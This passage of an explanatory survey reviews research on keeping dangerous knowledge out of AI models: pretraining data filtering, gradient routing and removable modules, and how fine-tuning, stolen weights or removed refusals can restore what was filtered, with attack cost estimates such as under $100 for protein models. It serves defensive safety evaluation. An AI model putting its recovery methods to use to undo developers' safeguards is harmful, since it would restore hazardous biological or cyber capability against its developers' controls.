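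Their explanation is that facts about virology come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that is hard to fill. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick up either from a few examples. Removing conjuring manuals keeps the magicians' chatbot from learning the tricks, but removing every story about an indiscreet magician would not teach it to keep secrets. Maini and colleagues suggested that some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model recognise and avoid it. Developers who filter out dangerous knowledge therefore still need refusal training for behaviour.

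### What developers disclose about their filters

By 2026 filtering was a common safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models whose developers have used it. O'Brien and colleagues also cite statements about filtering from OpenAI and Anthropic. But they found that none of these developers said precisely what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was or how they had checked the effect.

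Those details matter because "we filtered the data" could mean very different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested filters that removed from under 1% to over 8% of pretraining documents, and in Anthropic's experiment one choice of classifier appeared not to help. Even Anthropic's report, which describes its classifiers and gives scores, omits the size of the models and the share of text removed.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The model's developers reported that this substantially reduced its accuracy on mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere.

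Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. O'Brien and colleagues point to competition between companies and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Someone could also use the removed documents as a ready-made dataset for harmful fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld those documents, which shows that a developer can explain a filter without releasing what it removed.

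Another comment below O'Brien's summary notes that the positive findings from EleutherAI and Anthropic are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. Because of this secrecy, outsiders don't have enough detail to tell whether the difference comes from the filters, the models or the tests.

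## Filtering individual tokens, and the effect of model size

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, because dangerous and harmless sentences often appear in the same document. In early 2026 Rathi and Radford tried removing only the tokens related to the unwanted subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. Models this small would contain too little knowledge of weapons for filtering to make a measurable difference, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the field closest to it.

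Medical text was scattered across most of the documents, and only about 23% had no medical tokens. A classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of them as medical, but only half the tokens in those flagged documents were medical. Models can learn a surprising amount from such scattered text. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

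### Finding and hiding the tokens

Suppose a magician's biography mentions in passing that his best trick relied on turning over two cards as if they were one. A document filter can only keep or discard the whole biography, while a token filter marks just the words that give the trick away. With loss masking, the chatbot still reads the marked words, but training doesn't adjust its weights to predict them. With token removal, the developer also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the chatbot never sees them. Masking keeps the sentence intact, but the chatbot may still learn something about the secret by using it to predict the words that follow.

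Rathi and Radford needed millions of labelled examples to train a token classifier. They picked out 600 medicine-related features (recognisable patterns of internal activity) in a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. A much smaller classifier learned from these labels and sorted the full training text using a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. It reads in both directions, since a later word may show whether a "virus" infects people or computers.

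The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can filter more text as a precaution. The model then loses some harmless knowledge, though larger models lose less because they learn more from the text that remains. The developer also has to start early, because filtering that began 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning.

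### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

```
compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model
                   / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach
                     the same loss on the forget domain
```

Suppose the magicians train a filtered chatbot with 1,000 units of computing. If an unfiltered chatbot predicts conjuring manuals equally well after 10 units, the slowdown is 100-fold.

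For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The 7,000 figure is approximate. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size. An unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute would therefore have about 22 million weights, much smaller than any model in the main series, so the researchers presumably had to extend their trend line to reach it.

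The slowdown also measures only how well a model predicts text, and filtering directly interferes with that. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the 1.8-billion-weight models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores did not fall on subjects far from medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

Token filtering should be more precise than document filtering, and in one experiment it was. Researchers trained models with 521 million weights on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When both methods damaged medical knowledge equally, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less.

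Glarou and Jaggi found less of an advantage for token removal. In their models with about a billion weights, it raised the loss on answers to medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering. It also raised the loss on biology answers more, by 1.01 compared with 0.44. With either method, the increase for medicine was about three times the increase for biology. They tested only one strength of each filter at this size, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does mean that developers can't rely on token removal to spare neighbouring subjects.

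### Confidently wrong answers

Rathi and Radford also asked chat versions of their models common health questions and had Claude judge the answers. With token filtering, the answers were relevant or fluent three to four times less often than the unfiltered model's, and correct roughly 10 to 20 times less often. Some answers were circular. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. The model trained with document filtering was more fluent but still made errors, such as describing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare disorder of the pancreas.

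Nonsense answers are good when someone wants help with a weapon, but they can mislead a nurse who asks a harmless question about the removed subject, because fluent falsehoods are easy to believe. The developer would want the model to decline the nurse's question instead.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, which would make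 it useless as a product.

The researchers' explanation is that a model which has never seen medical words can learn to refuse whenever unfamiliar words appear. The same rule wouldn't work for rudeness, because the model knows rude words from harmless contexts. The rule is also crude. Small models trained with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to train them to refuse questions about one and help with the other.

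### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this level fastest, which makes the test tougher than one with a single fixed rate. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that replaces activations with noise. Glarou and Jaggi later ran a similar test but applied RMU to a model trained on data that had already been filtered by document.

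| Safeguard | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion weights: tokens needed, relative to RMU | Glarou and Jaggi, about 1 billion weights: tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 150,000 (with document filtering) |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 100,000 |
| Loss masking | 3 | – |
| Token removal | 13 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | – | 2,090,000 |

The RMU model began with a far higher loss than any filtered model, but its loss fell sharply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

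Token removal required nearly nine times as much text as document filtering in the first study, but only about twice as much in the second. The second study used smaller models and a different training algorithm, either of which could explain part of the difference. Both studies support the ranking, but the 13-fold advantage over RMU may not hold in other settings.

The last row of the table shows Glarou and Jaggi's method, which suppresses the subject while the model is still learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one gradient ascent step, which made some of the removed medical documents less probable. Gradient ascent often badly damages a finished model, but it did limited damage here, possibly because the ordinary training kept teaching the model useful predictions. The method's benefit grew with model size, from three times the tokens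 needed after document filtering alone in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. In the largest model, it also harmed biology performance less than token removal did.

But suppression had less effect on medical questions than on medical papers. After Glarou and Jaggi extended the fine-tuning, the suppressed model answered the questions about as well as the model trained with token removal. The amounts of text are also tiny, since one high-end chip can process two million tokens in less than a minute with a model of this size.

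### Viral proteins in models of five sizes

The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows in more detail how model size affects filtering. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, each on the same 315 billion tokens of protein sequences. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5%.

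They gave the models three tasks. In the first, the model guesses a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein. In the second, it ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. In the third, it predicts which distant parts of a protein touch when the protein folds. The table shows how a filter that removed all viral proteins, but not their relatives, changed the results on viral proteins in the first two tasks.

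| Weights | Rise in loss on hidden amino acids | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means the model gives the right amino acid about 16% less probability on average. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. In the third task, precision for the largest model fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

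Filtering therefore makes a bigger difference in larger models, although filtered models also improve with size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Roland and colleagues, who saw the same widening gap in language models, suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn things specific to each subject, and a filtered model has no text on the removed subject to learn from. A developer who worries about a model reaching a fixed level of danger still has to test the filtered model, because a large filtered model may know more than a small unfiltered one.

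The effect of filtering also varied between viruses, which averages over all of them don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the largest model. The unfiltered models had learned this family best, so filtering had the most to remove. In the model with 650 million weights, filtering had the least effect on some of the viruses that governments worry about most. The loss rose by only 0.008 on influenza A proteins and 0.07 on other human viruses on biosecurity control lists, compared with 0.36 on human viruses not on those lists.

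### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral sequences. They counted a model as recovered once its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. Recovery took the most compute for the largest model on the hidden amino acid task, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only a few points during fine-tuning.

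They converted this to money by assuming that an H100, a high-end AI chip, runs at 34% of its top speed and costs $4 an hour to rent:

```
operations per second:   989 trillion × 0.34   ≈ 336 trillion
exaFLOPs per hour:       336 trillion × 3,600  ≈ 1.21
hours:                   14 to 24 / 1.21       ≈ 12 to 20
cost, unrounded hours × $4:                    ≈ $47 to $79
```

The same conversion gives these costs for the other sizes, all with the broadest filter:

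| Weights | ExaFLOPs to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Recovering the filtered capability costs more in larger models, but so does pretraining them. Estimated the same way, one pretraining run of the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or nearly $19,000. An attacker could undo the filtering for less than 0.5% of that.

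The recovery was incomplete. On some individual mutation tests, the fine-tuned models still fell short of the unfiltered ones, by up to 0.136 in correlation. They also became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. But Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning that updates all the weights, and they acknowledge that other attacks may need fewer resources.

Their estimate of under $100 for the language model that O'Brien and colleagues filtered assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They add that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Both figures cover only the cost of computing.

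Fine-tuning on permitted data can also restore some of what filtering removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, but only 33% on a second set of tests. A biologist who adapts a filtered model for ordinary work might therefore unintentionally restore part of the missing ability. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead of the filtered one.

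### Does size make recovery harder?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each team chose the amount of pretraining text.

Suppose a small filtered model recovers after a million tokens, and one ten times larger recovers after two million. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, so the larger model would have had ten times as much. As a share of pretraining text, the tokens it needed to recover would be a fifth of the smaller model's. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, so the share would double. The two teams could therefore report opposite trends for the same behaviour.

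Other results only partly fit this explanation. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned language models of every size on the same half a million or so tokens, which restored less of the filtered capability in the larger models. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering, the text needed to restore the capability fell from 130,000 tokens in the smallest model to 100,000 in the largest, even though pretraining had grown ninefold. With token removal, it rose from 160,000 to 230,000. The amount seems to depend on the method and the subject as well as on model size.

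The evidence from proteins is also weaker at the largest size. Each token takes about 4.1 times as much computing in the model with 3 billion weights as in the one with 650 million. Dividing the larger model's 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, which includes the smaller model's range of 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. So on the hidden amino acid task, the largest model may have needed no more tokens than the next largest. The mutation task gives somewhat better support for a rise in tokens needed.

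Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Nobody has shown this yet, and attackers may be willing to pay more to restore larger models because they are more useful.

### Released models that rely on filtering

The question already matters for biology models that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out viral data as a safeguard. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason it is acceptable to release a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein study. Several of the study's researchers work at the institute.

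*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this safeguard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of viral sequences its developers had left out of the training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites this work and another fine-tuning study as evidence that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the other study improved some of Evo 2's dangerous abilities, but there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost performance came back.

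Most specialised biology models don't have even this much protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of the notable biology models that are not language models.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as the models, and their results give this some support. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance dropped mainly on those families, which means the models had learned little about them from the others. Restricting the sequences of a few dangerous families might therefore keep models from performing well on those families while leaving the rest of virology open to researchers. This would work best for data that laboratories have not yet published, since nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public.

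## Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts of the model

Data filtering has two practical drawbacks. The model learns from any dangerous document the filter misses. And a developer who also wants a version that knows virology, such as one for vaccine researchers, has to pretrain it separately. Anthropic says that doing this with a leading model would be prohibitively expensive. Some researchers therefore train on all the data but confine what the model learns from dangerous text to a part they can remove.

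### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose which weights each example can change. The whole network still predicts the text, and only the learning is restricted. GRAFT, described above, later used the same idea to isolate cheating.

Suppose the magicians add some spare neurons to their chatbot before pretraining and label every page that explains a card trick. In the layers that have spare neurons, training on the labelled pages changes only those neurons. After training, the magicians delete the spare neurons, which should remove much of the chatbot's knowledge of card tricks. They then train the chatbot briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage from the deletion.

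Cloud and colleagues found that this can isolate more than the labelled text. In one experiment, they let a language model learn to predict the word "California" only through one of the numbers passed between its middle layers. Afterwards, that number was also closely linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not labelled.

The researchers also tried the method on virology, using a model with 700 million weights. They chose 20 words, such as "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", and confined learning from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons harmed the model's performance on ordinary text as much as on virology papers. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two passages from virology papers. Its loss on virology papers was still 0.18 higher than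 before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher. The effect was specific to virology but small, and it remained when they left the 20 words out of the measurement.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. They reserve a few neurons in every layer, along with an attention head, a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens. They then treat text differently depending on its label:

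| Text | While the model predicts it | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | The whole network works | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled harmless | The reserved weights are set to zero | All the other weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The whole network works | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on harmless text trains the model to work without them, as it will have to once the developer permanently sets them to zero after training. Only some of the harmless text has to be used this way. In the main experiment, the researchers used a tenth of it and treated the rest as unlabelled.

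The 2024 method blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network, which also distorted the updates to earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the updates normally, then discard the updates to parts of the model that the example isn't meant to change. This does less damage to the rest of the model and keeps more of the dangerous knowledge out of it.

### Why mislabelled text ends up in the right place

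Dangerous documents without a label mostly don't spread their contents through the whole network, even though unlabelled text is allowed to change any weight.

Suppose the magicians have labelled only half of their conjuring manuals. Training on these teaches the reserved neurons to predict text about card tricks. When the chatbot is then trained on an unlabelled manual, the same neurons become active and already predict much of the text. That leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from, and most of the remaining learning happens in the reserved neurons. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They didn't see it in an older design that used only one module at a time, where the dangerous module took no part in predicting unlabelled text and so couldn't absorb it.

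Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. If they had filtered the training data instead and missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million weights.

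The researchers also checked which weights the stories would change without restrictions. Relative to their size, the reserved weights changed much more for Spanish than for English. But the other weights changed almost as much for Spanish as for English, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little leaked. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

In the story experiment, the researchers removed labels at random, and Spanish is easy to tell from English. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents with unusual wording. Those documents might also fail to activate the reserved neurons, so absorption could be weakest for the documents the classifier misses, which are the ones a developer needs it for.

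### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Each article had one label, so an article on medicine counted as harmless even if it contained a lot of biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

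The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else. The last column shows how much biology text it took to retrain the model to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
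| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

Masking removed the most biology and did much less damage to neighbouring subjects than the broad filter. It did more damage than the narrow filter, partly because it also removed biology found in medical articles. Masking also makes the model learn everything else more slowly. Shilov and colleagues give this penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in others, which would be a large sum on an expensive training run. The filtered models have negative figures for general subjects because the computing saved by leaving out biology was used to train them on more text about other subjects.

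Recovering the knowledge took seven times as much text as with the unlearning method RMU. The whole training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need text equal to about two-thirds of that. But filtering resisted recovery just as well. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, argues that routing handles mislabelled text better and allows more flexible access. The Wikipedia results support the point about labels, but they give no reason to expect routing to survive fine-tuning better than filtering.

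Some of the biology knowledge may also have been hidden rather than removed. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all were equally good on general subjects. At the start of fine-tuning, the loss on biology fell faster with masking than with the narrow filter, but after that the two followed the same course.

The models were too small to answer exam questions about dangerous subjects, so all these results concern how well they predict text. With the main settings, the model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, so that version would be of little use to biologists. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30%. The penalty after the deletion was still 88%, which means the removal was slightly worse than with either filter.

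### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to produce useful models both with and without the dangerous knowledge. Each layer of the network has a large core and one small module per sensitive subject:

```
output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + … + m₄·module₄(x)
```

Here x is the input to that part of the layer, and each m is a switch that the provider sets to 1 (on) or 0 (off). The magicians could have one module for card tricks and another for escapes, and turn on only the card-trick module for a member who has passed the card-trick exam. Setting a switch between 0 and 1 gives partial access. As the researchers turned up a module, the model's performance on that module's subject improved steadily, and its general performance barely changed.

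When the model trains on text about a sensitive subject, it uses both the core and that subject's module. The module always learns from this text, but in the main experiment the core learned from only half of the batches. On general text the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes used too, so that the core learns to work with and without modules.

Letting dangerous text change the core improves the complete model, though it seems to work against the purpose of making dangerous knowledge removable. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text changed the core. When it did so more often, the model performed better on topics whose modules were on, but it also retained more knowledge of topics whose modules were off.

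They measure both effects with a compute ratio:

```
compute ratio = training steps the baseline needs to reach the model's loss
                / training steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss
```

The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. Suppose it trains for 10,000 steps, and after 6,000 of them it predicts virology papers as well as the GRAM model does with the virology module off. The compute ratio is 6,000 / 10,000, or 0.6. An ideal model would have a ratio of at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on restricted ones.

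### Four subjects in a model with 800 million weights

In the main experiment the sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general web pages, papers and code. Each module had 49 million weights.

Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so it used five times as much computing as GRAM. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on general text and on both the switched-on and switched-off subjects. Four modules also allow 16 combinations. Virology performance stayed just as good with all four modules on, although the model had never trained that way.

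A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the basic comparison. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. But the adapters did worse when they were all switched on at once and when labels were incomplete. When the researchers hid half the labels in a test on a model with 400 million weights, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects (lower is better) was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both the adapters and filtering. GRAM was slightly worse than filtering on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. A developer with nearly perfect labels who needs only one subject at a time may therefore have little reason to choose GRAM, which is more complicated.

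A model with a ratio of 0.60 still knows a good deal about the restricted subject. An ordinary model could do as well with 60% of the computing power, which is a 1.7-fold slowdown, while Rathi and Radford measured slowdowns of 30-fold or more for filtering. Incomplete labels explain only part of this, since a GRAM model with 200 million weights scored 0.69 on restricted subjects with every label in place. The other reason is probably that the general text included educational web pages, which contain plenty of basic biology and computing. Switching off the virology module mainly removes what the specialist papers added.

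### Larger models and a small recovery test

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, so its effect also grew with model size. The evidence is weaker at the two largest sizes, where they trained only one model of each type. At 5 billion weights, they also changed how GRAM combined its updates, which made the virology module unusually strong.

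To test whether the knowledge would return, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from each restricted subject. For models with 800 million weights, this was about 1.3% of the text that the subject's module had learned from. They trained for up to 200 passes through these passages and recorded the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. A standard unlearning method, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text, lost most of its effect.

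That attack is very small compared with those of Shilov and colleagues, who used up to 92 million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues, who used 305 million. Roland and colleagues also used the same half a million tokens on the larger models as on the smaller ones, so some of the larger models' apparent resistance comes from an attack that was weaker relative to their size. They expect more data or computing to bring back part of the knowledge, as it does with filtering.

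### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

GRAM has to start with pretraining, so developers can't use it on models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, which is designed to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts after pretraining.

REX works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. REX proceeds as follows:

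1. It finds the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text uses much more often than general text does, and adds a copy of each to the model. It also weakens the originals.
2. It trains the router to send dangerous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. Dangerous text can change only the copies, apart from the router. General text can change only the original experts, which have to work without the copies.
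3. It deletes the copies and cleans up what remains with RMU.

The table shows Qwen3.5's scores on MMLU and on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. "Fine-tuned" means trained in the ordinary way on 250 million tokens of instructions, with life-science material left out.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
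| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Copies put back for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the copies removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The RMU cleanup removed the rest, even though fine-tuning easily undoes RMU. The copies hold relevant knowledge, since putting them back after the cleanup raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In another model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely lowered the biology score. But much of the knowledge was evidently also in the rest of the network.

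Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% in the last row, which they compare with 78.3% for the best rival method. That result is useful to a developer, who can fine-tune the model with the copies in place to absorb the relevant updates, then delete the copies just before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the relevant figure for them is 63.0%. This is still much better than RMU alone, but it came from ordinary fine-tuning with no biology. Jin and colleagues report no harmful fine-tuning, so we don't know how much an attacker with biology papers could recover.

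Removing biology knowledge lowered general scores on MMLU mostly in related subjects. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, although they make up only 15% of the questions. Results for cybersecurity were better. Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score fell from 57.6% to 28.2% with little loss of general ability, and direct fine-tuning raised it only to 35.9%.

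### Deleting a module or switching it off

A developer can use a removable module in two ways, which offer very different protection. The first is to delete the module before releasing the weights, so that nobody who downloads the model has it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject again, recover whatever leaked into the core, or put dangerous text in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to that last attack as models trained on filtered data.

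A provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep the modules and switch them on for approved customers. A vaccine laboratory and the public could then share one model, as they can today with Anthropic's two tiers, but the public version would lack some of the knowledge instead of relying on classifiers to block it. A prompt can't turn on a module, because the provider's software controls the switch.

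Switching a module off offers no protection if someone steals the complete weights. The thief gets every module, already sorted by subject, and can turn them all on without any fine-tuning. A provider could reduce this risk by storing the modules separately and loading them only on the servers that approved customers use. A thief who broke into the public servers would then get only the core. But the provider would have to run separate servers and lose some of the convenience of serving everyone from one model.

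Continued training could also weaken the separation. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would survive post-training, which every commercial model goes through. A reader on a forum asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually. A model that keeps learning while in use, or can work out missing facts for itself, might regain what the developer removed. When Roland and colleagues announced GRAM in July 2026, they described it as preliminary, and Anthropic had not used it in any production model.

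## Deliberate harmful fine-tuning as a test before release

No method described so far has reliably stopped people who hold a model's weights from restoring what the developer restricted. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore needs to know how dangerous the model could become once its safeguards are gone. The most direct way to find out is for the developer's own staff to remove the refusals before release, train the model on the dangerous subject as well as they can, and measure the result.

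### How the test works

The developer first decides what kind of attacker to imitate, since a hobbyist with one chip can do much less than a company with a data centre. Staff then fine-tune a private copy of the model as that attacker might, give it the tools the attacker would have and test its dangerous capabilities. Finally, they compare the score with a fixed limit, with the best model people can already get, or with both:

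```
fixed limit:            C(M*) < T
no worse than others:   C(M*) − C(best available) ≤ δ
```

Here M* is the model after harmful fine-tuning and C is its score on tests of dangerous capability. T is the score at which the developer would refuse to release the model, and δ is the largest lead over existing models that the developer will accept.

Suppose the magicians want to publish their chatbot's weights. They ask their best conjuror and best programmer to spend a month training a copy to explain as many card tricks as possible, and it ends up explaining 43 out of 100. The best chatbot already available to download explains 40. If T is 60 and δ is 3, the magicians' chatbot passes both tests.

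According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers of open-weight models before 2025 mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The paper's tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss show how misleading that measure can be. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero on a set of long questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. After harmful fine-tuning, it scored above the roughly 20% that experts scored.

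### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release that summer for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. The study used the larger version, which has 117 billion weights and fits on a single high-end chip. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data to remove hazardous biology and used deliberative alignment to train it to refuse harmful requests.

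Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect training material and has a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Training gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That comes to about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the same kind of chip. The attacker's minimum budget would be about 12% of that, and some 20,000 times the estimated price of the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

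OpenAI also used its own reinforcement learning system, which it uses to train its reasoning models. Few attackers could match that system. After a first round of training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its score on a general science test did not fall.

### Biology training with a web browser

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to answer questions while searching the web, because earlier work had shown that browsing considerably improves results on these tests. The researchers added training material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind human experts.

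They compared the result with a version of o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest models, and OpenAI had judged it to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
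|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
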